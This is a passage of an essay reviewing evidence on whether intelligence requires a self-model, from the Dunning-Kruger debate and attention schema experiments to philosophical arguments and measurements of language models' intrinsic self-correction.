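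The limits of the scale add to the effect. Magnus and Peresetsky (2022), in *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect*, point out that a student who usually scores 95 out of 100 has much more room to guess too low than too high. They had 665 students in Moscow predict their exam grades. A model containing only random error and these limits fitted the predictions almost perfectly.

Gignac and Zajenkowski (2020), in *The Dunning-Kruger effect is (mostly) a statistical artefact*, tested for two patterns that regression to the mean would not produce. If less able people have less insight into their ability, their self-estimates should scatter more widely around the trend relating self-estimates to test scores, and that trend should curve. Among 929 people who took an intelligence test, the scatter was about the same at every level of ability and the trend was almost perfectly straight.

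In *Comment on Gignac and Zajenkowski*, Hiller (2023) objected to how Gignac and Zajenkowski had converted people's self-ratings into IQ scores. Participants had marked one of 25 boxes to show how their intelligence compared with other people's. Gignac and Zajenkowski converted box 20 to an IQ of 135, which only about one person in a hundred exceeds. Hiller thought someone who ticks box 20 more likely means the top fifth or so, an IQ of about 112. If so, the original conversion would exaggerate the errors of able people and hide those of the less able. Gignac and Zajenkowski reran the analysis with Hiller's conversion and reported in *Still no Dunning-Kruger effect* (2023) that they still found no support for the effect.

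Dunning (2022), in *The Dunning-Kruger effect and its discontents*, answered the wider criticism with studies designed to avoid the problem. In one, researchers grouped economics students by their grades in earlier courses instead of by their scores on the exam whose results they were estimating. The effect was smaller but still present. In another, with more than 3,500 people in each of two experiments, the model that best explained the results assumed that poor performers were worse at telling whether their answers were right. McIntosh and Della Sala (2022), in *Overconfident defenders of the Dunning-Kruger effect*, replied that this assumption improved the fit only slightly, and that the difference could not be seen when the data were plotted by quartile, as is usual. They accept that the pattern is real and strong but deny that a lack of insight explains much of it.

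On the evidence so far, the critics are right about most of the pattern, though there may be a small real difference in insight. Both sides accept one psychological cause, which is that a wrong rule can feel right. In Dunning's example, people are asked what £100 will be worth after 20 years at 5% compound interest. Those who think interest adds up in a straight line very confidently answer £200, but the right answer is £265. KataGo's confidence in its doomed rings was a similar failure, because the same network both misjudged the position and estimated the chance of winning.

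The experiments by Hu and colleagues show why the dispute matters less here than it might seem to. In their study of Swahili words, the weakest quarter of learners overestimated their scores by 32 percentage points and the strongest quarter underestimated theirs by 13, as Kruger and Dunning would expect. Yet the weaker learners were better at telling which words they would remember. This ability is called discrimination, and learners need it to decide what to study again. The classic graph shows calibration, which is how closely people's estimates match their actual scores. *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* applies both measures to language models as well.

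Kruger and Dunning argue that people need skill in order to judge themselves well. Even if their explanation is entirely correct, it does not follow that skill requires self-judgement. A grammarian could easily recognise her own mistakes because she knows grammar, even if recognising them played no part in how she learned it.

### Nobody here lacked a self-model

These dissociations show that skill and the accuracy of self-judgement can vary separately, at least within the human range. They don't show what would happen to skill if self-judgement had no accuracy at all. The prefrontal patients' efficiency with dots was 0.46, so their confidence still carried information about whether their answers were right. The overconfident chess players knew their ratings and overestimated themselves by a limited amount. D.B. had no idea how well he was doing in his blind area, but he knew who he was and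 could report accurately on what he saw elsewhere.

Researchers can't easily find someone without a self-model to test, even among people with brain damage. *Preserved Self-Awareness following Extensive Bilateral Brain Damage* (Philippi, Feinstein and colleagues, 2012) describes a patient who remained self-aware after losing much of three regions, on both sides of the brain, that researchers often associate with self-awareness.

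## Why do some theories of mind say general intelligence needs a self-model?

The case that intelligence needs a self-model rests largely on theory. Marvin Minsky, Douglas Hofstadter, Thomas Metzinger and Michael Graziano each put a self-model at the centre of an account of the mind, but they were not all explaining intelligence, and some of their claims are about consciousness, meaning subjective experience. Even if consciousness needs a self-model, an unconscious machine might reason well without one.

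### Minsky: answering questions about oneself

Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research, gave an early version of the argument in his 1965 essay "Matter, Mind and Models". For Minsky, a model of something is anything a person can use to answer questions about it, as a traveller uses a map to answer questions about a town. People can answer some questions about themselves, such as whether they could carry a piano upstairs, without trying it, so their model of the world must include a model of themselves. To say what kind of thing they are in general, they need a further model that describes that self-model.

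Minsky used this to explain why people think of mind and body as separate. He thought people's models of the world have one part for physical matters and another for goals and meanings, so anyone who consults such a model finds two kinds of thing. He expected intelligent machines to be just as confused. The essay is about intelligence and deals with consciousness only by explaining what people believe about it.

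Minsky's argument works mostly because of how he defines a model. If general intelligence includes answering questions about oneself, it requires a self-model in his sense, just as answering questions about Mexico requires a model of Mexico. But this doesn't show that the self-model helps with anything else.

### Hofstadter and the language models

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made a bolder claim in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), that self-reference is at the core of intelligence. He argued that an intelligent system has to be flexible, so it needs rules for changing its rules, and more rules for changing those. This can't go on forever, so at some level the rules must act on themselves. Hofstadter called this a strange loop. He also thought that the sense of being an "I" comes from a loop in which the brain's symbols represent the brain's own activity. His theory therefore covers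 both intelligence and consciousness, though his later book *I Am a Strange Loop* (2007) is mostly about consciousness.

The step from the tower to the loop is weak because a tower of rules can also end in a rule that never changes. AlphaZero's play changed enormously during training, but the procedure that adjusted its network stayed the same. Hofstadter also guessed in 1979 that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, though it could only play chess.

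The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *LLMs and self-referentiality*, argues that the success of language models has refuted the larger claim too. They outperform most people at most well-defined intellectual tasks, and nobody had to build self-reference into the networks, the chips or the training. Developers do give a model standing instructions about its role and identity, but Aaronson thinks it could behave intelligently without them. The models discuss themselves better than most people could, but they learned to do so through the same training that taught them to discuss Pokémon and plate tectonics. Aaronson compares them to general-purpose computers, which can run programs that take their own code as input without engineers adding that ability, because they can run any program.

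Aaronson's argument is strong evidence that engineers don't have to design self-reference into an intelligent machine, but a trained network might still use information about itself. Image-recognition networks, for example, develop edge detectors in training and rely on them, even though nobody builds them in. Aaronson accepts that a follower of Hofstadter could say a strange loop emerges in the same way, but doubts that anyone who hadn't grown up with Hofstadter's book would find this a useful way to think about language models.

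The by-product account is most convincing for what models say about themselves and less so for self-monitoring. A model could not copy self-monitoring from a description of language models, and training would tend to produce it if it improved the model's answers.

### Metzinger: why experience seems to belong to someone

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger's self-model theory is about consciousness. In *Being No One* (2003), he argued that nobody has a self in the sense of an inner thing that owns their experiences. In his account, the brain builds a model of the whole organism but cannot recognise it as a model, much as someone looking through a clean window doesn't see the glass. The organism therefore takes itself to be the self that the model depicts.

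Metzinger thinks the self-model helps an organism control its behaviour, but he mainly uses it to explain why experience seems to belong to someone. He may not consider it necessary for every kind of consciousness. *Toward Criteria for Artificial Self-Consciousness* (Rousse, 2026) reports that he has since speculated that there could be awareness with no sense of its being "mine", and has argued that suffering requires that sense. His theory would matter a great deal for deciding how to treat an AI system, but it gives little reason to expect a system without a self-model to be bad at mathematics.

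### Attention schema theory

Michael Graziano, a neuroscientist at Princeton, starts his claims about control and consciousness from an analogy with the body. To move an arm well, the brain needs to track where the arm is and predict how it will respond, so it keeps a simplified running model called the body schema. Graziano and Webb (2015), in *The attention schema theory*, explain that if this model has the arm in the wrong place, the brain produces muscle forces suited to the wrong starting position, and the hand misses its target. They also note that people have trouble even holding an arm still when it is numb and hidden from view.

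Graziano argues that the brain faces the same problem with attention. Signals in the brain compete, and the winners get deeper processing and more influence over memory and action. A flash of light can win this competition automatically, but a person with a goal must also keep attention on one thing and away from others. Control theory, the engineering of steering complex systems, suggests that a controller does better with a model of what it controls. Graziano and other proponents cite the good regulator theorem, a 1970 result, in support. They conclude that the brain probably builds a model of its own attention, called the attention schema, which represents what attention is doing and predicts what it will do next.

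The claim about consciousness comes from the simplicity of this model. The schema contains nothing about neurons, because the brain doesn't need such details to direct attention. When people consult the schema, they find something invisible inside them that can take hold of an apple or a memory, and conclude that they have a non-physical awareness. Wilterson and Graziano (2021), in *The attention schema theory in a neural network agent*, call this simple model a caricature of attention.

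*Towards full-stack functionalist theories of consciousness* (2026) points out that a reason to think a model of attention helps to control attention is not yet a reason to think the same model explains consciousness. Only the claim about control bears on whether reasoning needs a self-model, and it could be true even if Graziano is wrong about awareness.

The attention schema, the brain's model of its own attention, has some bearing on reasoning. Wilterson and Graziano think complex planning in general depends on directing attention. To peel an apple, for example, you have to attend to the drawer, the knife, the refrigerator and the apple in the right order. If they are right, a person with a broken attention schema could react to things but would struggle to carry out a plan.

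The theory also predicts that people who are unaware of something can still attend to it but will control that attention badly. Wilterson and Graziano cite experiments in which people could not keep their attention on a stimulus they were unaware of, or suppress their attention to it when it was a distraction. These results fit the theory, but a weak signal might both go unnoticed and be hard to keep attending to, in which case the schema need not be involved.

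An attention schema is a form of self-monitoring, with some self-prediction. In Graziano and Webb's full account, the brain links this schema to a separate model of the self as a physical and mental agent, which lets a person conclude "I am aware of the apple". The artificial versions leave out this second model, so experiments with them can't show that anything needs a self-concept.

### Keeping an eye on a ball

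Wilterson and Graziano tested the control claim in a simple video game. A ball falls down a 10-by-10 grid for ten steps, changing direction at an unpredictable point, and the agent tries to catch it with a paddle. Random noise covers the grid except inside a 3-by-3 window, which the agent can move one square at a time. This window stands in for attention. The agent gains half a point for each step the ball is inside the window and loses half a point for each step it is outside, so perfect tracking earns five points. It also gains two points for catching the ball and loses two for missing it.

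The attention schema was a second grid that showed where the window was. The researchers trained five copies of a small neural network, each on 150,000 games. With the schema, the networks scored about 3.5 points for tracking by keeping the ball in the window for about 8.5 of the ten steps, and they caught about 70% of the balls. Networks trained without the schema scored only about 0.4 points for tracking, keeping the ball in the window for about 5.4 steps.

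An agent could in principle locate its window without the schema, because the window is a clear patch in a noisy picture. Wilterson and Graziano accept that a bigger network, or the same one with more training, might learn to do this. The result therefore supports the view that a self-model saves resources, but not the stronger view that the task is impossible without one. It is also debatable whether the network had a model of itself or just a good instrument, like a speedometer, since the researchers supplied the second grid and made sure it was always right.

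Piefke, Doerig and colleagues (2024) addressed this problem in *Computational characterization of the role of an attention schema* by letting the agent develop its own schema. Their second grid contained a square that the agent could move but had no built-in connection to the window. If the agent learned to move the square in a way that carried information about the window, it would have created a schema.

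| Agent | Tracking score (maximum 4) | Catching score (maximum 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Free to move the square | 3.74 | 1.73 |
| Square always copies the window | 3.73 | 1.77 |
| Trained with a free square, which then moved at random | 0.93 | −0.03 |
| Trained with a free square, which then disappeared | −0.82 | −0.89 |
| Trained with no square | −0.39 | −0.84 |

The agent learned to use the square as a partial guide to the window rather than a copy of it. When the researchers trained another network to predict the window's position, it was right 60% of the time from the noisy picture alone and 81% of the time when it was also given the square. Random guessing would have been right 1.6% of the time. The agent still scored about as well as one with a perfect copy. A self-model can therefore be quite inaccurate on its own and still give a system what it needs, if the system can combine it with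 other evidence.

Piefke and colleagues also varied the noise and found that the square helped most at intermediate levels. When every square outside the window was black, the window was easy to see, and scrambling the agent's use of its schema made little difference. An agent seems to benefit from a model of its attention when it can't easily tell from its surroundings where its attention is. However, Piefke and colleagues had removed the memory of earlier frames that Wilterson and Graziano gave their agent. The moving square may have partly substituted for memory, in which case some of the benefit came from having somewhere to store information.

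### Working alone and working together

Graziano also proposes that people use the same machinery to model other people's attention, which should make an attention schema useful for cooperation. *Attention Schema in Neural Agents* (Liu, Bolotta and colleagues, 2023) compared five agent designs in two games, where teams had to avoid ghosts or clean a maze together. The designs differed in whether and how they connected attention to an internal control network. In the design based on attention schema theory, this network learned to predict attention and could switch parts of it off. That design did best in both games, but the researchers call its advantage marginal and their results preliminary.

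Farrell, Ziman and Graziano (2024) later tested whether a schema makes networks better at recognizing each other's attention patterns, in *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks*. They used transformers, in which attention is a set of numbers that determine how much each part of the input affects the processing of the others. The researchers recorded a "sender" network's attention as it classified pictures, then scrambled half the recordings. A "receiver" network learned to tell the real recordings from the scrambled ones, a task on which guessing would be right 50% of the time.

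| | Receiver with schema | Receiver without schema |
|---|---|---|
| Sender with schema | 80.9% correct | 70.6% correct |
| Sender without schema | 54.6% correct | 52.8% correct |

A schema made a network slightly better at judging other networks' attention, but mainly it made the network's own attention much easier for others to judge. Farrell and colleagues suggest that when a network learns to predict its own attention, that attention also becomes more regular. Another possible explanation is that the schema networks could also switch off some of their attention scores. This left a sparser pattern, which may have been easier to tell from a scrambled one whether or not the network could predict it.

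In a second task, two networks took turns colouring the same picture and lost reward when they coloured the same spots. Pairs with schemas earned an average reward of 2.04, mixed pairs 1.91, and pairs without schemas 1.76. In the mixed pairs, the network without a schema learned to colour much more boldly than its partner, presumably because it could predict where the partner would colour. When networks worked alone to classify pictures, the schema gave no detectable advantage.

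Other results with transformers working alone are mixed. Saxena, Jurado Ruiz and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Schema-based Attention Control (ASAC)*, added a module that sorts patterns of attention into a limited set of codes and uses those codes to adjust attention. When a network had to answer two kinds of question about clusters of dots, such as whether they formed an equilateral triangle, the module raised accuracy from 78.7% to 96.7%. Most gains on language tests were under one percentage point, but accuracy rose from 58.7% to 62.4% on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Saxena and colleagues compared their networks with ordinary transformers, so some of the improvement may come from the module's extra capacity.

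In experiments on attention schemas, the largest effect was in a solo game, although researchers sometimes say that a schema helps a little on solo tasks and much more on cooperative ones. Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024) make this claim in *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, citing Liu, Bolotta and colleagues, who tested only cooperative tasks. Normandale, Afsharnia and colleagues, in *Frontiers of Self-Attention and Artificial Consciousness*, say the whole series of experiments showed improved cooperation, although the ball-catching agents played alone. The claimed pattern does hold in the experiments by Farrell and colleagues, where the solo gain was undetectable and the cooperative gain was about 16%.

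A better explanation is that the benefit depends on how hard attention is to track. In the ball game, the window stays where the agent last put it and can move only one square at a time, so an agent that loses track of it can't direct it. A transformer computes its attention anew from each input, so it has no window to track. When two networks work together, however, each has no access to the other's attention, which may be why a schema helps more in that case. If this is right, a language model benefits less from an attention schema than a person does, at least when it works alone.

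### Networks that predict themselves

An attention schema is a model of one process, but researchers can also train a network to predict its own internal activity in general. Premakumar and colleagues did this with networks that recognised handwritten digits, classified small photographs or judged whether film reviews were positive. Each network had a main task and the extra task of predicting the activity of some of its own units. Training minimised a combined error:

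total error = *w*₁ × (classification error) + *w*₂ × (average squared difference between predicted and actual activity)

The weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ set the importance of each task. A network can reduce the self-prediction error by becoming better at prediction, or by changing its activity so that there is less to predict. Training adjusts both the predictions and the activity, and the networks became simpler. The connection strengths in the last layer clustered more closely around zero, and an estimate of how many parameters each network effectively used also fell. The networks usually became simpler as the researchers put more weight on self-prediction.

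Simpler networks often perform better on new examples, but here accuracy stayed about the same or fell slightly on the two image tasks and rose slightly on the film reviews. When the researchers gave self-prediction too much weight, the smallest networks failed to learn the main task. The networks produced their classifications and self-predictions side by side, so they did not use the self-predictions to classify anything. Self-prediction changed the networks during training, and afterwards the researchers could remove the self-prediction part without affecting the classifications.

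In a harder kind of self-prediction, a network predicts what would happen if part of it changed. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) describes a method in which a network learns to predict the effects of deliberate changes to its own structure. Such a network could have information about the functions of its parts as well as their current activity.

An agent given information about itself may not use it. Xie (2026), in *Self-Monitoring Benefits from Structural Integration*, built small agents that looked for food and avoided predators, and gave them modules that estimated their confidence, predicted their internal states and tracked a kind of subjective time. In the basic version of the game, these agents ate 0.75 items of food per death, compared with 0.74 for agents without the modules. The modules' outputs had become nearly constant, and the agents ignored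 them.

Xie then rebuilt the agents so that their decisions had to depend on these signals. In a harder version of the game, where some food was poisonous and the predators' behaviour changed over time, the rebuilt agents ate 1.08 items per death. Agents with no self-monitoring ate 1.03, and slightly larger agents with no self-monitoring ate 1.18. None of these differences was statistically significant. The agents were tiny and the games simple, but the experiment is a reason not to assume that self-monitoring always helps. Xie suggests that the signals mostly repeated information the agents already had, but late and in less detail.

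### Can a rational being be blind to its own beliefs?

Some philosophers argue that the link between reasoning and self-knowledge is conceptual rather than a matter of engineering. In "Our Entitlement to Self-Knowledge" (1996), Tyler Burge argued that critical reasoning requires knowledge of one's own beliefs. He defined critical reasoning as assessing your own reasons as reasons and changing your mind accordingly. He argued that to do this, you must think about your beliefs as beliefs, and those thoughts must normally amount to knowledge, because otherwise you would often be criticizing beliefs you didn't hold.

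Sydney Shoemaker reached a similar conclusion by imagining a "self-blind" man, who is rational and intelligent and understands what a belief is, but can discover his own beliefs only as other people do, by watching what he says and does. Shoemaker argued that nobody could be like this. A rational man would see that there is something wrong with saying "It's raining, but I don't believe it's raining", so if he thinks it's raining, he will also be ready to say that he believes it. The same applies to all his other beliefs, so nothing will show that he is self-blind. Shoemaker also argued that rational people need beliefs about their beliefs to keep them consistent.

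Burge and Shoemaker both limited their arguments. Burge accepted that animals and young children reason without reasoning critically. Shoemaker's argument applies only to someone who already has the concept of belief, so it doesn't apply to AlphaZero. They give a reason to think that a certain kind of reasoner knows its own beliefs, but a system might solve very hard problems without being one.

Hilary Kornblith objects that even human reasoning depends on reflection much less than philosophers suppose. If you believe a shop is open and then see a "closed" sign, you stop believing it's open. You need to notice that the sign conflicts with the shop being open, but you don't need to think about your belief. Animals revise their expectations in this way too. In *On Reflection* (2012), Kornblith adds that if a belief were trustworthy only after you had reflected on it, you would need to reflect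 on your reflections too, and so on without end.

He also doubts that reflection is reliable. In a 1970s experiment, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, but the shoppers strongly favoured the one on the far right. When asked why, they talked about its quality, and nearly all denied that its position could have influenced them. People who examine their reasons in this way may become more confident without being more likely to be right.

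Kornblith's objection works against the claim that all good reasoning needs reflection, but part of the opposing view still holds. Suppose a program stores thousands of statements and derives a contradiction from them. To fix this, it must find which statements led to the contradiction, so it helps to have a record of what it derived from what. Programmers have built systems that keep such records since the 1970s. The record is information about the program's own reasoning, and in that sense a self-model, but the program doesn't need to represent the statements as *its* beliefs. It needs much less of a self-model than Burge's critical reasoner has.

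Rousse thinks a system like this lacks something important. A cat that hears a tin opener expects food, but it can't ask whether the sound is good evidence. A person can commit to a claim, notice that it conflicts with another, withdraw it because it was mistaken, and explain this to somebody else. Rousse doubts that a language model does the same when it changes its answer, since it may only be responding to new input. This difference affects whether we can hold a system responsible for what it says. But if a system drops its false claims as often as a person does, and keeps its true ones, its reasoning may be no worse without this kind of commitment.

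Even a reasoner that needs to know its own beliefs may not need much of a self-model. Rousse draws on the philosopher Richard Moran's idea that if someone asks whether you believe a food truck is closed, you normally answer by considering whether it's closed, not by examining your mind. Any system that can judge questions about the world could report its beliefs in the same way, if it knew how to use the words "I believe". But this wouldn't help it find out how often its beliefs are wrong. For example, if KataGo could have talked one move before it lost its rings, it would have accurately reported its false belief that they were safe.

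## What must a language model know about itself to correct its own mistakes?

Suppose a language model solving a word problem writes that 5 × 16 = 96. To correct this without help, it has to detect that something is wrong, find the bad step and fix it. If it multiplies 5 by 16 again and gets 80, it does all three at once. This requires reading the text and doing arithmetic, but no information about who wrote the text.

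Information about itself could still help the model at each stage. It might have a signal that it was unsure of the multiplication, which is self-monitoring. It might have learned that it often makes arithmetic mistakes, and so check the arithmetic first. It might also predict that a second attempt would be no better, which is self-prediction, and so keep its answer.

### When a second look pays

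Intrinsic self-correction is a model's revision of its own answer with no outside feedback on whether it was right. Its effect on accuracy depends on three numbers. Let *a* be the share of answers that are right at first, *f* the fraction of right answers that revision spoils, and *c* the fraction of wrong answers that it repairs. Then:

accuracy after revision = a(1 − f) + (1 − a)c

Suppose that when a model revises its answers, it changes 3% of the right ones to wrong and corrects 20% of the wrong ones. If its accuracy starts at 90%, it falls to 89.3%, because out of 1,000 answers the model makes 27 right ones wrong and corrects only 20. If its accuracy starts at 50%, it rises to 58.5%.

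Reitich (2026) calculates in *Correction and Corruption* that revision helps only if *c*, the share of wrong answers a model repairs, is greater than *f* × *a*/(1 − *a*), where *f* is the share of right answers it spoils and *a* is its accuracy before revision. At 90% accuracy, the repair rate must be more than nine times the spoiling rate, and at 95%, more than nineteen times. A model that is right 95% of the time will therefore lose accuracy if it spoils more than one in nineteen of its right answers, even if it repairs every mistake.

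Repeated revision doesn't solve this problem. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) shows that if the two rates stay the same in every round, accuracy approaches c/(c + f). In the example this limit is about 87%, so the model that started at 90% falls toward it and the one that started at 50% rises toward it.

The measurements in Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, show how much the starting point matters.

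| Model | Task | Right at first | Right answers spoiled | Wrong answers repaired | Right after revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | School maths | 17.4% | 19.1% | 35.0% | 43.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | School maths | 79.5% | 4.2% | 48.1% | 86.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Yes/no reading questions | 89.3% | 5.4% | 35.0% | 88.2% |

The two Llama models corrected the same share of their mistakes. The larger one changed a much smaller share of its correct answers, but it had so many correct answers that it still lost accuracy. Revision lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and task.

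Asking a model to revise its answers more readily doesn't solve the problem. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) found that changing the prompt involved a trade-off between keeping right answers and fixing wrong ones. Zhang tested five instructions with eleven models on the reading questions. All five lowered average accuracy, and the more forceful ones led to more additional errors than additional corrections.

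### From prompted revision to trained checking

Huang, Chen and colleagues coined the term "intrinsic self-correction" in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023). They asked models to answer a question, review the answer and then answer again. On school maths, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. On commonsense questions, GPT-3.5's fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round. Some researchers had earlier reported gains, but they had used the answer key to stop the revision whenever the model was right, so the model could not replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

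Reitich used the published totals to infer how many of its answers GPT-4 had corrected and how many it had made wrong. GPT-4 started with 191 right answers out of 200 and ended the first round with 183. Since only nine answers were wrong at the start, it corrected between zero and nine of them and changed between eight and seventeen right answers to wrong ones. When the answer key was used to identify its mistakes, GPT-4 reached 195, so it could fix four of the nine once they were pointed out.

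Developers then began to train models to check their work. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and training makes the kinds of text that led to high scores more likely. If checking a step makes a right final answer more likely, the model learns to check. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes two methods from 2025 that train models specifically to verify or revise their answers. It also cites DeepSeek-R1, which began checking its work spontaneously during large-scale reinforcement learning. Reasoning models now commonly check their work and backtrack, abandoning a line of thought to return to an earlier step. A reward for right answers doesn't require the model to represent itself, though it would also reinforce the use of a self-model that helped.

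Some of the ability seems to exist before this training. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that most of the models it tested missed errors in their own output that they caught in a user's message. Adding the word "Wait" after the error often led the model to correct it.

A model that has already checked its work has less to gain from revising it. Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025) tested several ways of prompting models to revise their answers in *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, which introduced the CorrectBench benchmark. In one method, the model writes and answers questions that test its draft. Claude 3.5 Sonnet used this method to correct 40.8% of its wrong answers on three hard sets of questions, but it also changed 7.5% of its right answers to wrong ones. At those rates, revision raises a model's accuracy if it starts below about 84% and lowers it otherwise. DeepSeek-V3, whose developers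 had trained it on checking patterns from R1, stayed close to its starting accuracy on most tasks.

The same method raised average accuracy across all the models from 18.6% to 37.4% on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. I don't put much weight on this gain. GPQA questions normally have four options, so guessing would score 25%, and a starting score below that suggests a problem with the first prompt or with how the models formatted their answers. Huang and colleagues had already found that some apparent self-correction came from giving the model better instructions the second time.

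### What noticing, locating and repairing draw on

If a system always gives its most probable answer and uses that probability as its confidence, it has no basis for preferring a different answer. To notice an error, it needs a second evaluation that can differ from the first. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) compare this to recognising that the name you came up with is wrong even though you can't recall the right one.

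In one experiment, Google's Gemma 3 27B answered more than 7,000 trivia questions. It was then shown each of its answers, asked whether the answer was correct, and allowed to answer again. Gemma accepted 98% of its right answers, but also 68% of its wrong ones. It changed nearly all the wrong answers it had rejected and about a quarter of those it had accepted. Roughly a third of these changes produced the right answer, and overall accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%. Gemma's failure to detect most of its errors seriously limited how many it could correct, but it usually couldn't correct even the errors it detected.

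The researchers also found a signal inside the network, at the line break just after the answer. Among Gemma's wrong answers, it predicted which ones the model would reject with an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.72 for the best prediction from the model's outputs. To test whether the signal helps the model notice errors, they scrambled the answer inside the network, which almost eliminated error detection. Restoring the original activity at the line break recovered about 74% of that detection.

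Gemma could also detect errors in answers it had not written. It was better at this than at detecting its own errors, perhaps because a model finds its own mistakes the most plausible. The signal looks like self-monitoring but seems to track how well an answer fits a question, whoever wrote the answer. Similarly, the program built to beat KataGo could use KataGo's predictions of its own moves to predict its opponent.

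The same activity gave some indication of whether Gemma could repair an error, which is closer to a fact about Gemma itself. The AUROC was only 0.61 for Gemma's own mistakes, though it was 0.77 in a smaller model, Qwen 2.5 7B.

Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, tested the stages of self-correction separately on 500 school maths problems. The models first judged whether their wrong solutions were correct. They then tried to fix the solutions, with and without their own hints about where the error was.

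| Model | Right at first | Wrong solutions | Noticed | Repaired without a hint | Repaired with its own hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 94.0% | 30 | 56.7% | 16.7% | 26.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 66.4% | 168 | 81.5% | 26.8% | 15.5% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 70.4% | 148 | 10.1% | 29.1% | 12.8% |

Claude 3 Haiku corrected nearly three times as many errors as it detected, presumably by solving the problem again, so a model can correct a mistake without first detecting it. GPT-3.5 detected 81.5% of the errors, far more than Haiku, but didn't correct any more than Haiku did. That 81.5% may overstate its ability to detect errors, because the test included only wrong solutions, and a model that called every solution wrong would have scored 100%.

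The hints made GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku worse, probably because the models were bad at locating their errors, and a hint that points to a sound step draws attention away from the faulty one. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which models could repair an error when told where it was but had trouble finding it. Li also argues that stronger models make deeper errors, which are harder to repair. That may be true, but the evidence is DeepSeek's five repairs out of 30, too few to show that it was worse at repair than the other models.

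A model's ability to correct its own mistakes seems to depend more on how easy the answer is to check than on anything the model knows about itself. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on several kinds of task, including SAT problems. A SAT problem lists conditions on true-or-false variables, such as "A or B must be true", and asks for values that satisfy them all. Finding such values can be very hard, but checking them takes one pass through the list.

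On SAT problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected about 74% of its wrong answers and changed none of its right answers to wrong ones, which raised its accuracy from 75.6% to 93.6%. On expert-level multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, it corrected about 12% of its wrong answers and changed 77% of its right answers to wrong ones. This is close to what would happen if it ignored its first answer and guessed again. The revision prompts differed between the two tasks, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference. The model had the same information about itself in both cases, but the SAT problems allowed it to check more of its work.

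A model may do better by looking at the problem again than by criticising its answer. In *Beyond Output Critique*, Rahmani, Wan and colleagues (2026) had models restate a problem as a list of its variables, constraints and goal before trying again. This raised GPT-4o-mini's average accuracy across five sets of puzzles and maths problems from 30% to 54%. When it criticised and revised its answer in the usual way, its accuracy fell to 25%. DeepSeek-R1 improved much less with restatement, from 69% to 72%.

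### Deciding whether to revise

Information about the solver is most clearly useful before revision starts. Whether revision helps depends on *a*, *f* and *c*, which are all partly facts about the solver. A model that could predict them for a given type of problem could avoid revising its answers when revision wouldn't help. But a designer can measure them on a sample of problems and switch revision on or off accordingly, so the model doesn't have to represent them.

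A signal about each answer could work better than a fixed rule for deciding when to revise. Zhang trained small classifiers to decide whether a model should revise, using features of its first answer such as its confidence. For Qwen2.5-7B on the reading questions, revising every answer lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while revising only the answers the classifier selected raised it to 86.0%. But for Qwen3-Coder-30B on questions about cause and effect, revising every answer raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, while using the classifier left it at 56.1%. These results are exploratory, because Zhang could not confirm in every case that the test examples were separate from the training examples. They suggest that self-monitoring can make revision more selective, though here a separate program had to act on the signal.

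### The same mistake under another label

Chen and colleagues tested whether it matters that a mistake appears in the model's own reasoning. They inserted a false claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a model's reasoning about a problem as one of its thoughts. They let the model continue for two turns and kept only the problems on which it failed to correct the claim. Then they told it to audit its reasoning and identify any wrong intermediate result.

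In the baseline condition, the model received only this instruction. In the other conditions, it also received an exact copy of the false claim, labelled as a message from the user, the output of a calculator or an entry in a memory block. One version of the user message began with "Wait". The original claim stayed in the model's reasoning throughout. Another language model then judged whether the response explicitly identified the claim as wrong.

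The experiment covered nine models and three kinds of problem in 12 combinations, with 30 problems in each. The table shows how often the models flagged the false claim in six of these combinations.

| Model and task | No copy | User message | Calculator output | Memory block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, maths | 16.7% | 43.3% | 43.3% | 70.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, maths | 0% | 60.0% | 3.3% | 86.7% |
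| Llama-3.3-70B, logic | 0% | 93.3% | 26.7% | 76.7% |
| GPT-4o, maths | 40.0% | 90.0% | 86.7% | 83.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, maths | 53.3% | 93.3% | 90.0% | 93.3% |
| gpt-oss-20B, maths | 76.7% | 93.3% | 80.0% | 93.3% |

In 10 of the 12 settings, at least one label produced a statistically significant rise, and the best label raised the rate by 23 to 93 percentage points. Picking the best of four labels makes a chance success more likely, but the rise remained significant in nine settings after a correction for the number of tests. In the two settings with no significant rise, the models already flagged at least two-thirds of the claims without a copy.

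The copy in the memory block might have helped only by drawing attention to the claim. To test this, the researchers repeated the claim inside Qwen's own reasoning, in the same position as the memory block. Qwen flagged it 23.3% of the time, compared with 70.0% when the copy was in the memory block. Warning Qwen that its previous thoughts might contain errors, which was true, did not help either. It flagged only one claim in 30.

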